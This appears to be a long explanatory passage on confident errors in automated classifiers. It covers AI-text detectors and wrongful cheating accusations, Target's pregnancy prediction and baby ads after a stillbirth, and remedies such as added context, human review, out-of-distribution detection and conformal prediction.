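Pangram claims 99.98% accuracy, according to the online publication Indicator. Pangram's *All About False Positives in AI Detectors* puts its false-positive rate on academic essays at 0.004% and quotes a rate of 0.51% from a white paper by Pangram's competitor Turnitin. At these rates, if a university received 100,000 human-written papers a year, Pangram would falsely flag four of them and Turnitin about 500.

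An outside test partly supports Pangram's claimed false positive rate. *Large Language Model Turnover Undermines Screening for Artificial Intelligence-Assisted Scientific Writing* (2026) reports that Pangram wrongly flagged one of 5,000 human-written abstracts, or 0.02%. The 95% confidence interval runs from 0.0005% to 0.11%, so the result is consistent with both the company's claim and a rate more than 25 times as high.

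Jabarian says in Chicago Booth Review's *Can You Catch AI-Written Reviews?* that a customer can't verify a vendor's claim of 99% success without running a benchmark like his. It also matters who runs the benchmark. Requarth notes in *The Problem with AI Detector Companies* that four Pangram employees co-wrote a widely reported study that used Pangram to estimate how much US news contains AI-written text.

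### Edited and disguised text

The detectors do much worse when a person and a language model have both worked on a text. Karr and colleagues had Google's Gemini 3 Flash produce new versions of their academic abstracts, then ran all the versions through Undetectable AI, a "humaniser" that rewrites text to avoid detection. These are the shares flagged for the papers from 2013 to 2015:

| Version | Pangram | GPTZero |
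|---|---|---|
| Original abstract | 0% | 0% |
| Gemini rewrote the abstract | 64% | 38% |
| Gemini wrote a new abstract from the article | 97% | 84% |
| All Gemini versions, after the humaniser | 1.5% | 4% |

An author who openly used AI to polish a text was therefore far more likely to be flagged than a cheat who used the humaniser. Karr and colleagues treat the rewritten abstracts as a stand-in for permitted language help. That is debatable, because their prompt asked Gemini to improve the prose and make it sound more human, which goes well beyond correcting grammar. Whether such help is misconduct depends on the rules of the course or journal, and the score contains no information about those rules.

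Jabarian and Imas found that Pangram performed well on text altered by another humaniser, StealthGPT, but they expected such results to change as detectors and humanisers adapted to each other. Epoch AI found that, even without a humaniser, Pangram and GPTZero each missed about a quarter of the scientific passages in which a model imitated a particular author. Indicator got Pangram to label 86% of 588 AI-written samples as human by exploiting its weakness with rhyming or repetitive text.

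Karr and colleagues also tested abstracts from 2023 to 2025, when some authors were probably using AI. Pangram flagged 27% of the theology abstracts and 2% of those in chemistry. It had flagged none of the 74 theology abstracts from 2013 to 2015, so it seems more likely that theologians had started to use AI than that their usual style triggers the detector. The researchers, however, read the difference between subjects as a sign that detectors behave unevenly across them.

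### Where the old criticism no longer holds

The leading commercial detectors now identify AI-written text better than chance. Illinois State University's *Why Don't AI Detectors Work?* tells teachers that no detector could do so as of mid-2024. That was doubtful even then, because the page cites a study in which detectors flagged about 63% of AI-written texts and 25% of human ones. Liang's 61% is also not the error rate of current detectors in general.

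Some open detectors still wrongly flag writing by non-native English speakers. *Style as a Confound* (Park, Jeong and Kim, 2026) tested 13 open detectors on academic manuscripts by such writers. Four simple detectors, which use measures such as the predictability of words, wrongly flagged almost all the manuscripts from before ChatGPT. Binoculars, which compares the probabilities from two language models, flagged almost none of them, so methods based on predictability don't have to fail on non-native writing. However, the test contained no texts known to be AI-written, so a detector that never flagged anything would have done just as well.

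Park and colleagues also compared each manuscript with a version corrected by a professional editor. After editing, the share that the detector MAGE wrongly flagged fell from 16.7% to 7.6%, while the share that Fast-DetectGPT wrongly flagged rose from 25.2% to 31.6%. The topics and authors hadn't changed, so the detectors were reacting to style. One of the three researchers works for the company that supplied and edited the manuscripts.

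There is less evidence on how commercial detectors perform on non-native writers' text, and much of it comes from the vendors. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) cites research in which carefully developed detectors weren't necessarily biased against these writers. *The Misclassification of Autistic Writing as AI-Generated* (2026) mentions Turnitin's report that it found a significant difference only in texts under 300 words, and adds that evidence of similar errors about autistic writers is so far anecdotal.

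In a paper described by University of Florida (2026), Traynor and colleagues call commercial detectors "poorly suited for deployment in academic or high-stakes contexts". This doesn't necessarily conflict with the detectors' low false-positive rates, because a detector that rarely flags human writing as AI-written can still be easy to evade.

### Accusations at universities

Orion Newby, a student at Adelphi University, got zero for an essay on Christian and Islamic civilisations. According to Dagens PS's *Skolan sade att jag AI-fuskade*, which draws on an interview in The Times, his professor explained that Turnitin had put the probability of AI authorship at 100%. The university found that he had broken its rules and gave him a choice between exclusion and a plagiarism workshop.

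Newby insisted that he had spent hours on the essay and said that the university refused to show him its evidence. His family spent over $100,000 on a lawsuit, and in January 2026 a judge ruled in his favour. He is back at the university with a clean record. Dagens PS describes this as the first known case in which a student successfully sued a university over an accusation of using AI.

Pangram's score is the percentage of a paper's sections that it flags, according to NeurIPS, a machine-learning conference that used Pangram to check submissions in 2026. Pangram flags a section if the probability of AI-generated text exceeds 75%, so a paper could score 100% even if the probability for every section were only 76%. Turnitin may calculate its percentage differently. None of the four tests in the table of false positives included Turnitin, so they can't show how reliable its score was in Newby's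 case.

People can also make this kind of mistake without a detector. In 2026 a student sued the University of Michigan after an instructor accused her three times of using AI for course papers. CBS News' *University of Michigan student accused of using AI suing school* reports her claim that the accusations relied on opinions about her style and on "AI comparison" texts generated from her own outlines. An essay will share ideas and structure with a chatbot's text based on the same outline, whoever wrote the essay, so the resemblance is weak evidence of AI use. A fairer comparison would include essays that other people wrote from the same outline.

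The student says she gave the university written proof of her work. She also submitted documents explaining that her anxiety and obsessive-compulsive disorder can make her writing formal in tone and meticulously structured. According to the complaint, quoted in The Independent's *Michigan student accused of AI-generating papers sues for disability discrimination*, the instructor had publicly described himself as "paranoid and inclined to see AI everywhere". The university put her on disciplinary probation and withheld a grade. Reason's *U Michigan Student Sues Alleging Wrongful Discipline for Unauthorized AI Use* (2026) reported in July that she can't sue anonymously. There is no known ruling on whether the accusations were justified.

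Some students accused of using AI have been cleared without going to court. Wallace (2026) reported in October, in *Senior at UH Downtown prevails after being accused of handing in assignments*, that a senior at the University of Houston-Downtown had received an F for supposedly AI-generated assignments and won an appeal. Ars Technica described an earlier case in which a student showed an honour board the editing history of his document. The board found no evidence of cheating, but the stress of preparing his defence had given him panic attacks.

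Tian told Ars Technica in 2023 that he didn't want people to use GPTZero to punish students, although the company advertised it as "built for educators". Dagens PS reports that Vanderbilt, Yale and Johns Hopkins don't let teachers use detectors as evidence in accusations against students. Karr and colleagues would allow a detector's score as one piece of evidence, alongside drafts, editing histories and the student's own explanation.

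An editing history can show an essay growing over several days, but a student could type out a chatbot's answer by hand. Illinois State University suggests talking to students about their work, since someone who didn't write an essay will probably struggle to explain it. But the Michigan student says in her complaint that her disabilities make it hard for her to defend herself aloud under questioning, so a poor interview might not mean that she didn't write the essay.

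## Recommendations and purchase prediction

A retailer's software uses records of events such as purchases, searches and clicks to produce scores for products a shopper might buy or for changes in her life. It then uses the scores to choose what she sees. She rarely learns what the software has inferred about her, and the only trace may be a coupon or an advertisement, whereas a student usually finds out when a detector flags an essay.

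### From purchases to a pregnancy score

The best-known example comes from the American retailer Target. *How Companies Learn Your Secrets* (Duhigg, 2012) describes how the company gave each shopper a code, the Guest ID, whenever it could. Target linked the code to the shopper's purchases, coupons, refunds, helpline calls and website visits, and to details such as age and estimated salary.

Target wanted to reach women in the second trimester of pregnancy, before rival shops learned of the baby from public birth records. Its statistician Andrew Pole built the prediction roughly as follows:

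1. He started with women on Target's baby-shower registry, who had given the company their due dates.
2. He looked for purchases that changed as the date approached. These women bought more unscented lotion around the start of the second trimester, and supplements such as zinc and magnesium in the first 20 weeks.
3. He combined about 25 products into a "pregnancy prediction" score and an estimated due date.
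4. He scored every regular female shopper in Target's national database, which gave the marketing department a list of tens of thousands of women who were probably pregnant.

Target hasn't published the formula, but Bayes' rule shows how weak clues can combine. Suppose 2% of shoppers are pregnant, which is odds of 1 to 49. Suppose also that pregnant shoppers are three times as likely as others to buy unscented lotion, four times as likely to buy zinc and three times as likely to buy large bags of cotton balls. If these clues are independent, a shopper who buys all three has odds of 36 to 49, or a 42% chance of being pregnant.

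Duhigg also gives an 87% chance of pregnancy for Jenny Ward, a fictional shopper who buys cocoa-butter lotion, a large handbag, supplements and a bright blue rug. A Target employee made up the example, so the figure doesn't measure the model's performance, although people sometimes quote it that way. If 2% of shoppers were pregnant, a pregnant shopper would have to be about 330 times as likely as any other shopper to make these purchases for the 87% to be correct.

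An online advertising system similarly scores each ad it could show. In a simple design, it multiplies the estimated chance of a click by what a click is worth, then shows the ad with the highest score. An ad with a 2% chance of a click worth 50 cents therefore beats one with a 5% chance of a click worth 10 cents, even though the user is less likely to want the first ad.

A purchase record doesn't show who the item was for or why the customer bought it. Kindelan (2018) notes in *Woman demands change from tech sites like Facebook, Instagram* that somebody who buys a present for a friend's new baby will start to get baby ads too. Duhigg once added some pacifiers to his shopping at Target just to see how the computers would react. The record also doesn't show what has happened since the purchase, unless the change produces data that the software can use.

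### The angry father in Minneapolis

About a year after Pole built the model, according to Duhigg, a man walked into a Target near Minneapolis with coupons for baby clothes and cribs that the company had sent to his daughter, who was still at school. He asked whether the company was trying to encourage her to get pregnant, and the manager apologised. When the manager phoned a few days later to apologise again, the father apologised to him because his daughter was due in August.

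The source for the anecdote is one unnamed employee who took part in the conversation. Target told Duhigg that almost all the statements in his summary contained inaccurate information, but wouldn't identify the inaccuracies, so its response doesn't show whether the anecdote is true.

Even if the conversation took place, the model may not have selected the daughter. In *Did Target Really Predict a Teen's Pregnancy?*, Piatetsky (2014) reports the doubts of Eric Siegel, who runs the conference where Pole presented his work. Siegel points out that Duhigg only implies a link between the model and the coupons. He also argues that Target disguised its baby offers, for example by putting a lawnmower advertisement next to one for nappies, so the booklet shouldn't have alarmed a father.

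The argument that Target disguised the offers is the weaker of the two, because the daughter's coupons could have been part of an earlier mailing. An executive told Duhigg that Target began mixing the offers after it learned that some women reacted badly. Siegel also has an interest in the reputation of his field.

*Target didn't figure out a teen girl was pregnant before her father*, a 2020 essay reproduced in the AI Incident Database, makes a better objection. If Target had sent baby coupons to women at random, some would have reached pregnant teenagers whose fathers didn't know. If 2% of the women were pregnant, 100,000 random mailings would reach about 2,000 pregnant women, so one correct hit isn't evidence that the model was accurate. Target hasn't published the model's precision or the share of pregnant customers it found.

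The precision of Target's pregnancy predictions may have been quite low. Piatetsky quotes the statistician Kaiser Fung, who thinks Target mixed its offers because many of the recipients weren't pregnant. A wasted coupon does far less harm than a false accusation of theft, and mailing coupons to many women who aren't pregnant can still be profitable. If a mailing costs $1 and earns $20 on average from a pregnant woman and nothing from anyone else, Target would profit on average by including every woman with more than a 5% chance of being pregnant.

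In the anecdote, though, the prediction was right, and the father was the one who lacked information. Lotion and zinc are proxy features, but here they would have led to the correct label. The story is a poor example of a classifier's mistake and belongs in a discussion of privacy, because it is about a company inferring something private and revealing it to the wrong person.

### Baby advertisements after a stillbirth

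The experience of Gillian Brockell, a video editor at The Washington Post, is much closer to a confident error. Her son was stillborn in November 2018, when she was 32 weeks pregnant. When she went back to social media, she still got ads for maternity clothes and nursery goods. In an open letter to technology companies, which the NZ Herald reprinted, she describes clicking "I don't want to see this ad" and giving the reason "It's not relevant to me". She then got ads for nursing bras, pushchairs and DVDs about getting a baby to sleep.

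Brockell concluded that the software had inferred from her answer that she had given birth. "I was trying to teach it that I wasn't pregnant anymore," she told BuzzFeed News in *This Mom Of A Stillborn Baby Is Calling On Tech Companies*. Her explanation is plausible, but no company confirmed it. Parents often buy pushchairs and nursing bras before the birth, so she could have seen the same ads if the software still classified her as in late pregnancy. Either classification was wrong, and "not relevant" was a poor correction because a woman who had given birth or finished her shopping could give the same answer.

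She had left plenty of evidence of a pregnancy, including hashtags such as "#babybump", a post thanking friends for coming to her baby shower, and one or two clicks on maternity ads. Evidence that a pregnancy has ended is usually scarcer. Not clicking counts for very little, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose pregnant women click 2% of baby ads and other women 0.2%. One click multiplies the odds of pregnancy by ten. An ignored ad multiplies them by only

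$$\frac{1 - 0.02}{1 - 0.002} \approx 0.98$$

so it takes about 127 ignored ads to cancel a single click.

A system can also go wrong by relying on what usually happens next. Brockell's letter mentions 24,000 stillbirths a year in the United States, where there are nearly four million births annually. Software that assumed every late pregnancy ended with a healthy baby would be wrong about all 24,000 of those women despite being right more than 99% of the time. The assumption is much less accurate early in pregnancy. Golpayegani (2021), in *Pregnancy loss and unethical algorithms*, puts pregnancy loss at one in four and objects that ad systems identify pregnant women after a few searches but don't adapt when a loss occurs.

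Brockell did leave some signs of her loss. She had searched for "baby not moving", stayed off social media for three days, then posted an announcement that contained the word "stillborn" and drew about 200 crying emojis from her friends. The search is ambiguous, because many women who make it go on to have healthy babies, and Facebook may never have received what she typed into Google. Three days of silence could equally follow a normal birth. But the announcement was on social media, and a simple word search could have found it.

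Correcting one company's record wouldn't have corrected other companies' records. The credit-monitoring company Experian emailed Brockell to "finish registering your baby", although she had never started. Experian didn't immediately reply to BuzzFeed News, and it is unknown how the company learned of the pregnancy.

Rob Goldman, then Facebook's head of advertising, apologised and pointed to a setting that blocked ads about parenting, which he admitted "still needs improvement". Twitter said it was continuously working on its advertising products. At the time, Facebook's setting covered only alcohol, pets and parenting, according to The Mighty's *Woman's Open Letter After Her Son's Stillbirth Captures How Painful Social Media* (2018). Brockell had tried to find it in the days after the stillbirth but couldn't. After she found it and blocked parenting ads, she got an ad about adoption, Kindelan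 reports.

Brockell asked for the ads to stop automatically, since they had started without anyone asking her. This would require companies to infer a stillbirth from private posts, which some parents might find as intrusive as the original ads. But a mistake would do little harm, because a woman who is still pregnant would only see fewer ads for prams. The software could therefore act on fairly weak evidence, as long as it stopped the ads without telling her why.

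### Asking for fewer baby ads

Companies have mostly responded by adding settings that let users limit sensitive ads. Google extended its ad limits to pregnancy and parenting in April 2022, according to 9to5Google's *Google now lets you limit gambling, dating, pregnancy, and other sensitive ads* (2022). According to Google's help page, these ads are on by default, the limit works only while the user is signed in, and searches can still bring them up. A bereaved parent who has limited these ads may therefore see them again after searching for medical information.

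Facebook introduced a "See less" button for ad topics in 2021. In *Why am I Still Seeing This*, Castleman and Korolova (2024) tested it with 201 people, who sent in the ads from their feeds in three rounds about a week apart. They assigned each person a topic, parenting or weight control, and asked a random half to choose "See less" for it. The table gives the share of ads on the assigned topic, counting loosely related ads as half.

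| Group | Before | About a week after the request |
|---|---|---|
| Parenting, "See less" | 16.3% | 13.9% |
| Parenting, no request | 13.0% | 19.1% |
| Weight control, "See less" | 3.8% | 11.4% |
| Weight control, no request | 2.9% | 16.1% |

Part of the increase probably comes from the study itself, because participants who saw no ads on their topic had to visit relevant advertisers' websites. The differences between the groups weren't statistically significant, and Castleman and Korolova call the button ineffective, which is a little too strong. For both topics the figures moved in the direction expected if the button helped somewhat, and with at most 22 ads per person the study could easily have missed a modest effect.

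The button seemed to help least among women aged 25 to 45, the group for whom it was most likely to matter. Among those women who had asked for fewer parenting ads, the share rose from 15.5% to 18.3%, while among the other participants who had asked, it fell from 18.7% to 4.1%. This difference was significant only at the study's lenient 10% level.

Castleman and Korolova suspect that the button was built for an older kind of advertising. It stops advertisers from selecting people by their interest in a topic, but Meta's newer Advantage+ tools don't require advertisers to select an interest. The software instead finds an audience using people's past purchases and browsing and the behaviour of similar users, so a request about a named topic may have no effect. Meta doesn't disclose which ads use these tools, so the researchers couldn't test this explanation directly.

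A British campaigner, Tanya O'Carroll, went further and demanded that Facebook stop using her data for targeted advertising altogether. According to the BBC's *Facebook to stop targeting ads at UK woman after legal fight*, her feed filled with baby ads in 2017, before she had told people she was pregnant. As in the Target story, the pregnancy was real, and the objection was to software inferring it. Meta replied that advertisers could target only groups of at least 100 people. That prevents an advertiser from singling her out, but everyone in such a group could still be a woman whom the software has labelled as pregnant.

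Meta agreed to stop targeting O'Carroll with ads. The Information Commissioner's Office, the UK's data regulator, had intervened in the case, and maintains in its *Statement on O'Carroll vs Meta* (2025) that targeted online ads are direct marketing, which people have a right to object to. A complete opt-out doesn't depend on the software recognising a topic, so it avoids the weakness that Castleman and Korolova suspect in "See less".

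### Amazon's baby-registry emails

On 19 September 2017 Amazon emailed customers that "someone great" had bought a gift from their baby registry. Many had no registry and weren't expecting a child. The email wasn't based on a prediction that they were. Digital Commerce 360 (2017) cites an estimate by eDataSource, a company that tracks marketing emails, that the message went to 5.7 million people. Amazon sent an apology about six hours later.

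Some recipients wondered whether Amazon had worked out something about them. GeekWire (2017), a news site that also got the email, asked whether Amazon knew something GeekWire didn't. Amazon blamed a "technical glitch". Reuters reported in *Amazon sends accidental gift email to shoppers due to glitch* (2017) that the company did not give the cause or the number of accounts affected.

The wording of the email supports Amazon's account. It announced a supposed purchase, whereas a system that predicted pregnancies would have had a reason to send offers. The choice of recipients also fits that account. Roberts (2017), in *Amazon Emails Customers With Fake Baby News*, asked around Fortune's office and found that most of the colleagues who had received the email had once signed up for a baby or wedding registry, though at least one never had. An eDataSource analyst guessed that somebody had selected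 the recipients with a database query that nobody double-checked. A mailing fault is therefore the most likely explanation, but it has not been established.

The cause made little difference to people who had lost a baby. Becker's Hospital Review quotes a woman whose registry was still active five months after a stillbirth (*Amazon's inadvertent baby registry emails 'salt on the wound' after miscarriages*). The fault triggered a message to her based on a record that was already out of date.

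### Learning only from what people see

People ignore most bad recommendations. Missed predictions are even harder to notice because, as the 2020 essay on Target points out, pregnant customers who got no coupons had no reason to complain to a manager.

Such errors can also go unnoticed in the company's own data, because the company can record clicks only on things it has shown. Suppose a website can show a man ads about babies or gardening. He has just bought a present for his niece, so the software overestimates his interest in babies. It always shows the topic with the higher estimate and updates that estimate from his clicks.

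| Topic | Real click rate | First estimate | Estimate after 10,000 ads |
|---|---|---|---|
| Babies | 5% | 6% | about 5% |
| Gardening | 10% | 4% | 4% |

The estimated click rate for baby ads settles at about 5%. This is still above the 4% estimate for gardening ads, so he never sees one and the software never collects the clicks that would correct its error. A calibration test on the ads he saw would not reveal the problem, because the predicted and actual click rates are both 5%, even though he would have clicked on gardening ads twice as often. This is a feedback loop, in which the system's choices determine the data it learns from, and those data then support the same choices.

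Brockell's clicks may have had a similar effect. She clicked on maternity ads that Facebook had already chosen to show her, and each click could then count as new evidence that she wanted more. When Instacart's out-of-date stock predictions sent a shopper to an empty shelf, the shopper reported that the item wasn't there. But an ignored ad doesn't show whether the user is bereaved, uninterested or just busy.

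Showing some ads at random breaks the loop. If 5% of the 10,000 ads in the example were about gardening regardless of the estimates, those 500 ads would get about 50 clicks instead of the predicted 20, and the software's estimate would rise. With thousands of topics instead of two, the website would have to show far more unwanted ads to get the same information about each.

Random choice would also have let Target test its model. The company could have withheld the coupons from a random half of the women on Pole's list and compared what the two halves bought. Duhigg writes that Target's sales of mother-and-baby goods "exploded" after the campaign began, and that its revenue grew from $44 billion in 2002 to $67 billion in 2010. Neither fact shows how many sales the predictions caused, because pregnant women buy nappies anyway.

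## What reduces confident errors, and at what cost

The obvious remedy for a classifier that lacks context is to give it more context. Researchers have tested this mostly with online comments, because they can show or hide the comment that a post replies to (its "parent") and compare the results.

### Showing the parent comment

Pavlopoulos, Sorensen and colleagues (2020), in *Toxicity Detection*, gave 250 comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages to two groups of crowd workers. One group saw only the comment, while the other also saw the comment it replied to and the title of the discussion. The groups' labels differed for 13 comments, or 5.2%. Nine of these were labelled toxic only by the group that saw the context, and four only by the group that didn't.

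The first group labelled 11 comments toxic and the second labelled 16, but they agreed on only seven of these. The other 13 comments changed label, which is a small share of all the comments but a large share of the 20 that at least one group called toxic. Some of these changes may be due to chance, because each group gave only three ratings per comment.

The team then collected labels for another 20,000 comments, half of them from people who saw the context. They compared classifiers with and without access to the parent comment, testing both kinds against labels from people who had seen it. The table gives the AUC, for which guessing scores 0.5 and a perfect ranking scores 1.

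| Classifier | Comment only | With the parent |
|---|---|---|
| BiLSTM, an older type of network | 0.564 | 0.580 |
| BERT | 0.735 | 0.735 |
| BERT, trained on 100,000 other comments | 0.781 | 0.817 |
| Perspective | 0.793 | 0.819 |

Pavlopoulos and colleagues found no consistent improvement, and the gains in the last two rows weren't statistically significant. But only about 30 of the roughly 2,000 comments in each test set were toxic, so the experiment could easily have missed a moderate benefit.

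Overall accuracy can also hide a real benefit. Suppose the right label depends on the parent comment for 5% of comments, and showing the parent to a classifier raises its accuracy on those comments from 20% to 60%. This corrects 2% of all labels. If the longer input also causes new mistakes on 2% of the other comments, 1.9% of all labels become wrong, and overall accuracy rises by only 0.1 percentage points.

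Xenos, Pavlopoulos and colleagues (2021), in *Toxicity Detection can be Sensitive to the Conversational Context*, looked separately at the comments for which context matters. They took 10,000 news-site comments that people had already labelled without context and had new raters label them with the parent comment visible. The yes/no toxicity label stayed the same for 94.7% of them. When the share of raters who found a comment toxic changed, it usually fell. For example, "Keep the hell out" sounds hostile until one sees that it answers a question about a film's title.

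Adding the parent comment clearly reduced Perspective's error only on comments where that share had changed by at least 20 percentage points. Even with the parent, the error was larger on these comments than on the rest, probably because Perspective was trained on labels from people who hadn't seen the context.

### Which context helps

Later work suggests that the choice of context matters. *Leveraging LLMs for Context-Aware Implicit Textual and Multimodal Hate Speech Detection* (2025) cites studies in which generic context had little effect or made results worse, and others in which selected context raised the F1 score by 2 to 6 points. In one study where selected context helped, earlier replies made it easier for a classifier to identify the targets of hateful comments, which makes sense because a comment may say only "they" about a group named earlier in the thread.

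A model may also need training to make good use of context. *VASTU* (Goyal, Zhan and colleagues, 2026) gave the same models three versions of each input. The task was to predict which Reddit comments their communities had voted up most, rather than which were abusive. The prompted models received only instructions, while the fine-tuned ones had also trained on labelled comments from these communities. The figures are again AUCs.

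| Model | Comment only | Plus a description of the community | Plus the parent as well |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, prompted | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| GPT-5-mini, prompted | 0.53 | 0.54 | 0.55 |
| Gemma-3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.65 | 0.66 | 0.71 |
| Qwen3-4B, fine-tuned | 0.64 | 0.65 | 0.70 |

The parent comment helped the fine-tuned models most. Even without context, these far smaller models did better than GPT-4o with all of it. A short description of a community evidently can't replace thousands of examples of what its members like. The comments date from 2016 and 2017, and popularity depends partly on timing and luck, so no model could score close to 1 on this task.

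### When context makes things worse

Extra context can also strengthen a mistake. In *"You" Is Not Toxic*, Yue (2026) had language models label 1.25 million news comments that crowd workers had already rated. Claude Haiku 5.5 flagged as toxic 12% of the harmless comments containing no "you" or related form such as "your", and 51% of those containing four or more. A single human rater flagged 6% and 10%. Haiku flagged "I recommend you also read this awesome article" as toxic, but not the same sentence with "they" in place of "you".

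People deeper in a thread address each other more often, so Haiku's labels made discussions seem to get more toxic with every level of reply, while the crowd's labels showed a slight fall. Showing Haiku the parent comment widened this gap among replies, from 1.29 percentage points per level to 1.59, even though the parent shows that "you" is the person being answered. Human raters who saw the parent also found no rise in toxicity.

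Yue then replaced "you" with "they" throughout the sample. This removed two-thirds of the false trend when Haiku was given each comment alone. When Haiku was also given the parent comment, changing both comments removed only a quarter of the false trend among replies in which either comment addressed someone. Something else about two people answering each other, possibly disagreement, apparently also affected Haiku's classifications.

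Information about the speaker carries a similar risk. *Who Speaks Matters* (Malik, Ng and colleagues, 2024) added a phrase such as "The Indian person said" to the start of 3,000 sentences. When the phrase named the speaker as African-American, the smallest model, Llama-3-8B, changed its hate-speech label for 24% of the sentences, while GPT-4-turbo changed 2.3%. Llama-3-8B also changed 13% of its labels when the speaker was British, so some changes may have come from turning a statement into a quotation. Adding a neutral phrase such as "A person said" would have tested this. The models date from 2024, and the larger ones were already much more stable.

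A classifier can use any added input as a proxy for what it is meant to detect. According to *Navigating Shortcuts*, models tend to rely on a shortcut like this when the relevant features are noisier than the spurious ones. In abuse detection, the forum's name is always clear, but an insult can be hard to tell from a joke. If most of the abuse in the training data comes from one football forum, a classifier that receives forum names may flag harmless posts by that forum's members.

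Some context is also private. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (2026) describes the writer's membership of a community as essential for judging whether a slur is reclaimed. Its posts came without this information, so the annotators had to assume that the writer belonged to the group. A platform could ask users about their ethnicity or sexuality, or infer it from their activity. Many people would object to either, and inferring it would require another classifier, which would make its own errors. A parent's medical photographs don't show why somebody took them, and that context is in family messages.

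A system could limit this intrusion by fetching context only when it is likely to matter. Xenos and colleagues trained a model to predict, from a comment alone, whether seeing the parent comment would change people's ratings, and it achieved an AUC of 0.80. The 250 comments it picked from two million included clearly more context-sensitive ones than 250 random comments did. The model would still miss a comment that gives no hint that it depends on what came before.

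### Passing doubtful cases to people

If better context isn't available, the classifier can abstain, which means declining to answer or passing the case to a person. Two numbers describe the result:

$$\text{coverage} = \frac{\text{cases the classifier answers}}{\text{all cases}} \qquad \text{error among answered} = \frac{\text{wrong answers it gives}}{\text{cases it answers}}$$

Suppose a classifier makes 50 errors in 1,000 cases, and its operator sends human reviewers the 200 cases with the lowest confidence scores. If these contain 30 of the errors, 20 remain among the 800 cases the classifier still answers. Coverage is 80%, and the error rate among answered cases falls from 5% to 2.5%.

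The reviewers check 200 cases to find 30 wrong answers, which takes nearly seven hours at two minutes per case. They also make mistakes, especially if they see the classifier's label first, as the experiment with radiologists showed. If they get 10 of the 200 wrong, the system makes 30 errors in 1,000 cases, or 3%.

The benefit depends on how many of the errors have low scores:

| Errors among the 200 lowest scores | Errors left in 800 | Error among answered |
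|---|---|---|
| 30 | 20 | 2.5% |
| 10 | 40 | 5.0% |
| 5 | 45 | 5.6% |

In the second row, choosing 200 cases by confidence works no better than choosing them at random. In the last row, errors tend to have higher confidence scores than correct answers, so abstention makes the remaining answers less reliable. Most of MiniMax's errors on HateCheck would escape review because its stated confidence in them was high. Temperature scaling doesn't help find such errors when there are only two labels. It changes the confidence percentages but keeps the cases in the same order, so the same 200 go to the reviewers.

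Even when confidence scores are too high to take literally, they often help identify errors on familiar data. *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (Hendrycks and Gimpel, 2016) found that a network's wrong answers on CIFAR-10, a set of animal and vehicle images, had an average score of 80%. Yet a randomly chosen right answer had a higher score than a randomly chosen wrong one 93% of the time, so rejecting answers below a high enough threshold would catch many of the errors.

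The best threshold depends on costs. If $p$ is the chance that the classifier's answer is right, a perfect review is worthwhile when

$$(1-p)\,C_{\text{error}} > C_{\text{review}}$$

If a mistake costs £50 and a review costs £2, people should check every answer with less than a 96% chance of being right. This rule needs well-calibrated scores, because an overconfident classifier will give many doubtful cases a score of 98%, and nobody will review them.

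### Detecting unfamiliar inputs

Abstention is also useful when an input is unlike anything in the training data. The simplest detector uses the classifier's own top score. It treats an input $x$ as unfamiliar if

$$\max_k p_k(x) \le \delta$$

where $p_k$ is the softmax score of label $k$ and $\delta$ is a threshold that the developer chooses. This is the baseline that Hendrycks and Gimpel tested. It needs no retraining, and it can work even though unfamiliar inputs often get high scores, as long as familiar ones get even higher scores. The AUC here is the chance that a familiar input scores above an unfamiliar one.

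| Training data | Unfamiliar data | Average top score on unfamiliar data | AUC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Animals and vehicles | Photographs of scenes | 72% | 0.95 |
| Handwritten digits | Printed letters | 92% | 0.85 |
| Words in news articles | Words in tweets | 81% | 0.80 |
| Words in news articles | Words in blogs | 93% | 0.61 |

In the last two rows, the classifier labelled words as nouns, verbs and so on. Blogs resemble news articles more than tweets do, and the detector was only a little better than guessing on blogs. This is a serious weakness for the public cases. A crisp packet in a hand looks much more like a pistol in a hand than a landscape looks like a cat, so a detector of this kind might not flag it as unusual.

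Even a detector with a good AUC can send many familiar images to review. If the operator sets the threshold $\delta$ so that 95% of familiar inputs pass, a system that processes 10,000 familiar images a day will set aside 500 of them.

*Igeood* (2022) notes another limitation, which is that softmax tends to concentrate nearly all of the score on one label. A stronger method, the energy score, uses the raw outputs before softmax:

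$$S(x) = \ln\left(e^{z_1} + e^{z_2} + \dots + e^{z_K}\right)$$

The energy is usually defined as $-S$. In the animal classifier, raw outputs of 8, 3 and 1 give the same top score as −2, −7 and −9, but $S$ is about 8.0 for the first set and −2.0 for the second. A threshold between those two values would flag the second set as unfamiliar.

The energy score can also miss unfamiliar inputs. In the ReLU networks that Hein and colleagues analysed, the leading label's raw output can keep rising as an input moves away from the training data. $S$ then rises too, so a bizarre input gets the score of a very familiar one.

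Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried adding a part to the network that learns to reconstruct the input, since a poor reconstruction suggests that the input is unusual. This outperformed the baseline on some tasks but not all. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) still described the simple baseline as hard to beat, though that judgement is now five years old.

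### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction replaces the single label with a set of labels that contains the right one at a chosen rate, say 90% of the time. The classifier stays the same. The simplest version works like this:

1. Set aside $n$ labelled examples that played no part in training. These are the calibration examples.
2. For each one, compute $1 - p$, where $p$ is the score the classifier gave the right label. A large result means that the classifier did badly.
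3. Sort these results from smallest to largest. For a hit rate of $1-\alpha$, take the one in position $(n+1)(1-\alpha)$, rounded up, and call it $q$.
4. For a new input, return every label with a score of at least $1-q$.

With 99 calibration examples and a target of 90%, $q$ is the 90th smallest result. If $q$ is 0.85, the set includes every label with a score of at least 15%. A photograph scored 99% "dog" gets the set {dog}, while one scored 55% "dog", 40% "cat" and 5% "horse" gets {dog, cat}.

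The guarantee comes from an argument about ranking. If the new case comes from the same source as the 99 old ones, its result is equally likely to land in any of the 100 places in the combined ranking. It therefore has a 90% chance of landing in the first 90, in which case the set contains the right label. The guarantee holds even if the classifier is badly calibrated, although a poor classifier will return large sets.

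The argument no longer holds if new pictures come from a different source than the calibration examples. A photograph of a goat may still get the set {dog}, because the calibration examples included no goats. Even when the animal is a familiar one, blur may push the correct label's score below the 15% cutoff in 30% of pictures, so the set contains the correct label only 70% of the time. An operator can recalibrate with recent examples if it learns the right answers quickly. Instacart can do this because its shoppers report what is on the shelves, but a school rarely gets new pictures of real guns.

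The guarantee also holds only on average. A 90% hit rate could mean 95% on four-fifths of the inputs and 70% on the rest. This can make the guarantee useless for rare events. If one camera image in 1,000 shows a gun, a system that always returns {no gun} is right 99.9% of the time even though it misses every gun.

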